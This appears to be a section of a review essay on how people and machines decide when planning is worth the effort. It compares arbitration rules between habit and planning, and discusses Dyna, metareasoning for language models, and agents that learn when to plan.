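Carolina Feher da Silva and colleagues question whether planning is the more effortful strategy. In *Rethinking model-based and model-free influences on mental effort and striatal prediction errors* (2023), they report that instructions that led people to plan more correctly also reduced their mental effort. They argue that people can save effort by relying on planning alone instead of switching between strategies. They also found flaws in earlier brain studies that reported both model-free and model-based signals in the ventral striatum. In their own analyses, they found no evidence of the model-free signal there.

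The result about effort does not rule out every kind of cost-benefit decision. Clear instructions may make planning easier, and people should plan more when it is easier. They could still use less effort overall, just as a good map makes it easier to work out a route. In reply to such criticism, Held and colleagues make the related argument that it would be just as informative if people were choosing between a correct model and a simpler, incorrect one.

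The result is more damaging to the idea that people who don't plan correctly are saving effort through habit. They may be working harder, but with a mistaken idea of the task. A mistaken idea can't by itself explain the stakes effect, because the stakes changed from trial to trial while each person's instructions stayed the same. People seem to put in more effort when it is worth more. But someone with a mistaken idea of the task might also think harder when the stakes are high, so the effect doesn't prove that people were relying on habit when the stakes were low.

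## How could a brain or a machine decide when to plan?

Deciding whether planning is worth the effort can take effort too. A traveller might decide whether a detour is worth planning by imagining each possible route and how long it would take. By the time they have an answer, they have done most of the planning. They could first ask whether that calculation is worth making, but then they face the same problem again, without end. Kool and colleagues take this regress, which Boureau and colleagues discussed in 2015, as a reason to look for a rule that takes very little thought to apply.

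### Rules for choosing between habit and planning

Their 2018 chapter compares four earlier rules with their own. Under the rule of Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), the brain estimates each action's value by both habit and planning, and uses the less uncertain estimate, meaning the one with the smaller variance. The habit estimate is uncertain when a person has little experience, and the planning estimate is uncertain because the brain has limited computing resources.

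Lee, Shimojo and O'Doherty (2014) propose a rule based instead on each strategy's reliability, meaning how accurately it has been predicting what happens. A planner with an accurate model of its environment can usually predict where an action leads, and a model-free learner with accurate stored values can usually predict the reward. The rule turns the average reliability of each strategy into a weight like w, with a fixed bias towards habit to allow for the effort of planning.

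Keramati and colleagues (2011) compare the value of information, which is how much planning is likely to improve the choice, with the reward that habit could have earned in the time planning takes. Pezzulo and colleagues (2013) compare the value of information with a fixed penalty for planning. In their version, planning is most useful when an action's value is uncertain and the options are close in value.

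Kool and colleagues propose that the brain keeps a running average of the reward each strategy earns in a given task, and subtracts a penalty from the average for planning. They call the results controller values. The brain would learn these values by model-free learning, storing one for planning itself just as it does for particular actions. Looking up a stored value takes almost no effort, so the brain can decide whether to plan without having to plan that decision too.

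### Which rules explain the stakes effect?

Kool and colleagues argue that the four earlier rules do not readily explain why people plan more when the stakes are high. Working through the rules with fivefold stakes suggests that this is right for two of them:

| Rule | What it compares | Effect of fivefold stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Daw, Niv and Dayan | Uncertainty of the two value estimates | None |
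| Lee and colleagues | Reliability of the two sets of predictions | None before the choice |
| Keramati and colleagues | Value of information and reward lost while planning | More planning, if the reward lost is a long-run average |
| Pezzulo and colleagues | Value of information and a fixed cost | More planning |
| Kool and colleagues | Average earnings, with a cost for planning | More planning, if planning earns more |

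If the variance is 1 for planning and 2 for habit, multiplying all rewards by five makes the variances 25 and 50. Planning is still less uncertain, so the choice of strategy stays the same. A cue about stakes doesn't make either strategy's predictions more accurate, so it doesn't change the choice under Lee and colleagues' rule either.

The value of information, by contrast, depends on how much reward a better choice would bring. Suppose there is a 20% chance that planning would reveal an option worth 3 points more. Planning is then worth 0.6 points at normal stakes and 3 points at fivefold stakes. If the effort of planning is equivalent to losing 1 point, a person should plan only when the stakes are high. Kool and colleagues object that these rules favour planning when stored values are uncertain, and that the stakes do not affect this uncertainty. But uncertainty is only part of the value-of-information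 calculation, and they say only that the rules are "not immediately able" to explain the effect.

The Daw task may be a bigger problem for these two rules. Its rewards are noisy and its options are close in value, and Pezzulo and colleagues' rule favours planning under those conditions. Yet planning earns almost no extra reward in this task, and people did not plan measurably more when the stakes were higher. The rules could explain this only if people could tell in advance that planning would not help, and working that out brings back the regress.

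### Could people learn controller values fast enough?

Controller values fit the stakes results best, but people may struggle to learn them from reward alone. In the revised task, payoffs range over nine points, while full planning earned about half a point more per trial than pure habit. If all payoffs are about equally likely, someone comparing their average earnings with each strategy would need more than 400 trials for a half-point difference to reach twice its standard error, and participants in the 2016 experiment had 125. The two strategies also often favour the same option, in which case the reward gives no evidence about which strategy is better.

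People could learn faster by paying attention only to trials where the strategies disagree. They may also arrive with expectations about when planning helps. Kool and colleagues leave this open, but suggest that rewards might directly reinforce the use of a strategy, or that people might judge effort by rough cues without measuring how demanding the task is.

An average for the whole task also can't explain a change from one trial to the next. The brain would have to multiply the stored advantage of planning by the stakes, or store separate values for high and low stakes. Either seems possible, but each adds an assumption to the basic idea.

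Some evidence suggests that brains track when a particular circuit is useful. *Adaptive Cost-Benefit Control Fueled by Striatal Dopamine* (Frank, 2025) describes an experiment in which mice sometimes had to run on a wheel to bring a reward closer and sometimes got the reward whatever they did. In the dorsomedial striatum, a region involved in choosing actions, dopamine rose as the reward approached if running mattered and fell if it didn't. Frank suggests that this signal reflects how useful the region's computations are, and so helps determine whether the region should control behaviour. This is close to what controller values require, although the mice were learning whether running mattered, not whether to plan.

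### What happens when the task changes?

Like stored action values, controller values change only through experience. A simple way to update the estimated advantage of planning, A, would be:

new A = old A + η × (latest advantage − old A)

Here η is a learning rate. Suppose A is 0 because planning has earned nothing extra, and the task then changes so that planning earns 0.5 points more per trial. If planning costs 0.3 points and η is 0.05, A takes 18 trials to exceed the cost. This assumes the person sees the exact advantage on every trial, which would require them to keep trying both strategies. Someone who has stopped planning altogether might never notice the change.

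Held and colleagues' experiment may show this kind of lag. Students who had got used to seeing the same pair of ships still planned less after the pair began to change more often.

Controller values are also coarse if the brain keeps only one set per task. In the revised task, planning helps mainly when the pair changes, but a single average favors the same strategy on every trial. A person could store separate values for "same pair" and "different pair", but would then have less experience for learning each one.

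### Using a model to train habits

A brain or machine can also use planning to improve its habits, so that it has less need to choose between them. Richard Sutton's Dyna, a learning method from 1990, does this by using a model to generate practice for a model-free learner. In Krueger and Griffiths (2018), in *Shaping Model-Free Reinforcement-Learning with Model-Based Pseudorewards*, the version of Dyna works as follows:

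1. The learner takes a real action and updates its stored value.
2. The model records the action, where it led and the reward.
3. The model picks a number of past actions at random and replays them.
4. The learner updates its stored values as if the replayed actions were real.

In the earlier example from the revised task, a player got only 2 points from the red planet but still had a stored value of 8 for the red ship in the second pair. If they mentally replayed a trip in that ship before the next trial, they could lower its value to 2 without flying it. They would then choose purple at once when the second pair appeared. The fitted model would count this as planning even though they did none when choosing, so a high w can't show when the thinking took place.

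Kool and colleagues describe an experiment by Gershman, Markman and Otto (2014) that looked for this kind of practice in people. Participants learned the layout of a small two-step task, and then that action A earned more than action B at the first step. Next, they did only the second step and learned that A led to the worse of two places. Then they chose between A and B again, knowing that only rewards from the first step would count.

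A planner should have ignored the second step, and a simple model-free learner had never experienced the two steps together, so neither should have switched to B. Yet people shifted towards it. A demanding extra task reduced the shift when people did it during the second-step practice, but made no difference when they did it during the final choices. A short rest before the final choices increased the shift. This suggests that people had updated their stored values beforehand and were not planning as they chose.

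Dyna needs spare time. It also needs a reasonably accurate model, because practising with a wrong one trains the wrong habits, and a way to choose what to practise. Picking past actions at random avoids the regress but wastes practice on values that are already right.

Krueger and Griffiths propose using the model to change the learner's rewards instead. The model gives the learner small bonuses or penalties based on the difference in value between its new position and its old one. These don't change which route is best. They tested this in a maze with 121 locations, 50 of them walls, where the goal was 24 steps from the start. After 24 rounds of calculation by the model, the learner could find the shortest path on its first attempt. It also needed less computing time than Dyna. But the maze never changed, so the test doesn't show how well either method would adapt to a new goal.

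People can also plan the first few steps and use stored values for the rest. Keramati and colleagues (2016) found signs of this in a three-step task, though people under time pressure relied on habit for every step. If the cost-benefit account is right, higher stakes should make people plan further ahead before they use stored values.

### Machines that learn how long to reason

Gershman linked this research to machines in *Computational Rationality*, a 2015 *Science* article with Eric Horvitz and Joshua Tenenbaum. Kool and colleagues cite it for the idea that a decision-maker can choose how to think by weighing the expected reward against the computation and time required.

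Computer scientists had studied this problem for decades under the name metareasoning, or reasoning about how to reason. In 1991, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald defined the value of a computation as the expected improvement in the final decision minus a penalty for doing the computation. An agent should keep thinking while some computation has a positive value and then act. *Learning to select computations* (2017) treats this as a reinforcement learning problem in which the actions are computations and each one carries a penalty. An agent that learns in advance how to choose computations doesn't have to work out the value of each one from scratch.

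In *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024), De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues applied the idea to language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They scored each piece of reasoning by how much it raised the probability of the correct answer, minus a penalty for every token (a small unit of text). The model wrote four pieces of reasoning for each question, and the researchers trained it on those that scored above average.

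They compared this with STaR, a method that trains models on reasoning that leads to correct answers, whatever its length. Averaged over tests of science, common sense, maths and logic, their method gave these results:

| Model | Accuracy with STaR | Accuracy with their method | Tokens with STaR | Tokens with their method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 47.4% | 50.1% | 223 | 171 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.9% | 63.5% | 215 | 146 |

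The models used 23% and 32% fewer tokens with no loss of accuracy, but only the smaller one became more selective about when to reason at length. It used 50% fewer tokens on easy questions than on hard ones, compared with 34% under STaR. For the larger model, the figure was 36% with either method, so it mostly learned to write less on everything. De Sabbata and colleagues build on Russell and Wefald and do not cite Kool and colleagues.

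### Machines that learn when to plan

In *Learning When to Plan*, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025) studied language models playing Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft. At each step, a model could write a new plan or keep its old one. The researchers first trained a small model on 1,024 games played by a larger model that planned at varying intervals, and then used reinforcement learning to improve the small model's play.

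| Model | When it plans | Score | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, no extra training | Never | 0.343 | 560 |
| Large, no extra training | Every four steps | 0.379 | 11,511 |
| Large, no extra training | Every step | 0.349 | 38,836 |
| Small, trained without plans | Never | 0.298 | 878 |
| Small, trained with plans | When it chooses | 0.387 | 1,714 |

The small model slightly outscored the best large one with 85% fewer tokens, but only the small one had extra training. Comparing the two small models is more informative. Training with plans raised the score from 0.298 to 0.387 but used about twice as many tokens.

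Planning at every step did worse than planning every four steps. In a separate graph-search task, models that planned constantly kept backtracking. Kool and colleagues' account doesn't include this harm, because it assumes that more planning takes more effort but doesn't make choices worse.

It was also hard to teach the model when to plan by penalizing it for planning. In early runs, penalties often made it stop planning altogether, so the researchers removed them. In a separate test, penalties reduced planning but barely changed the score. Paglieri and colleagues suggest that trained models may come to plan without writing the plan down. They also argue that written plans could make agents safer, because people can steer them. Their agent collected diamonds when it followed human plans, but never did so alone. Their work resembles Kool and colleagues' cost-benefit account but does not cite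 it.

Labiosa and Hanna (2026), in *When to Plan*, study a problem closer to the choice between habit and planning. Their agent could use a fast policy, which picks the next move immediately, or a planner, which searches several moves ahead. Each move took one unit of time, and planning added half a unit for each step planned. The fast policy was trained on only half of the tasks. A meta-policy learned to choose between the two based on the fast policy's uncertainty, the distance to the goal and its own recent choices. None of these inputs required a search, so the agent avoided the regress of having to plan in order to decide whether to plan.

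The table gives the total time spent planning and acting, so lower is better:

| Environment | Learned choice | Best fixed strategy | Always the fast policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing boxes | 24.3 | 44.7 | 133.0 |
| Door and key | 25.1 | 27.2 | 135.2 |
| Robot arm | 12.2 | 30.0 | 132.4 |
| Maze | 19.3 | 24.5 | 56.2 |
| Open navigation | 39.6 | 41.2 | 140.8 |

By choosing when to plan, the agent took 4% to 59% less time than the best fixed strategy. It also planned less when planning took longer, much as people do when planning gets harder. In another experiment, run in three of the environments, the fast policy learned by copying the planner's moves, and the agent eventually stopped planning. This resembles Dyna, except that the fast policy copied actions instead of learning from simulated rewards.

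Labiosa and Hanna cite Kool and colleagues' 2018 work as related research on people. They do not use its controller values, but their agent does learn from experience when planning is worth the effort, which is the core of Kool and colleagues' proposal. *A Cognitive Framework for Autonomous Agents* (2026) instead describes an agent that compares how reliable each system's predictions are, as Lee and colleagues proposed. Unless its designers add something else, such an agent probably won't plan more just because the stakes are higher.

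### What could designers take from the human research?

None of these studies tests Kool and colleagues' account in machines, so any lessons for designers are inferences. The most practical lesson is to check whether planning increases reward before devoting computation to it. Kool and colleagues did this by simulating players with different values of w, and Paglieri and colleagues similarly varied how often their models planned. In the graph-search task, one stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did worse when it planned frequently than when it never planned. An elaborate system for deciding when to plan would help little there.

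The human research also suggests that planning should help most when rewards change at a pace the agent can learn and actions reliably lead where it expects. Labiosa and Hanna's results partly support this. When they added a little randomness to the effects of actions, the share of fast moves rose from about 45% to 70%, and long plans fell from about 20% to 5%. But their agent had to finish each plan without checking whether it was still working. An agent that could stop and replan might still benefit from long plans.

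Designers should also expect stored policies to lag when goals change, and an uncertainty score may not catch this. If several networks have learned the same route to an old goal, their outputs can still match after the goal has moved, which keeps the uncertainty score low. Labiosa and Hanna tested a fast policy that improved over time, but left open whether their agent could cope with one that got worse.

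The burden of planning is easier to measure in machines than in people. An engineer can count tokens or seconds and set a penalty for using them, whereas researchers have to infer from a person's choices how much weight they give to mental effort. The engineer still has to set the right penalty, as Paglieri and colleagues found when their penalties stopped the model from planning.

The number of tokens a language model writes while reasoning also can't be used as a measure of w, because long reasoning is not the same thing as model-based control. A model may write hundreds of tokens on a maths problem without predicting the result of any action, and it may have done some planning internally even when it answers immediately.
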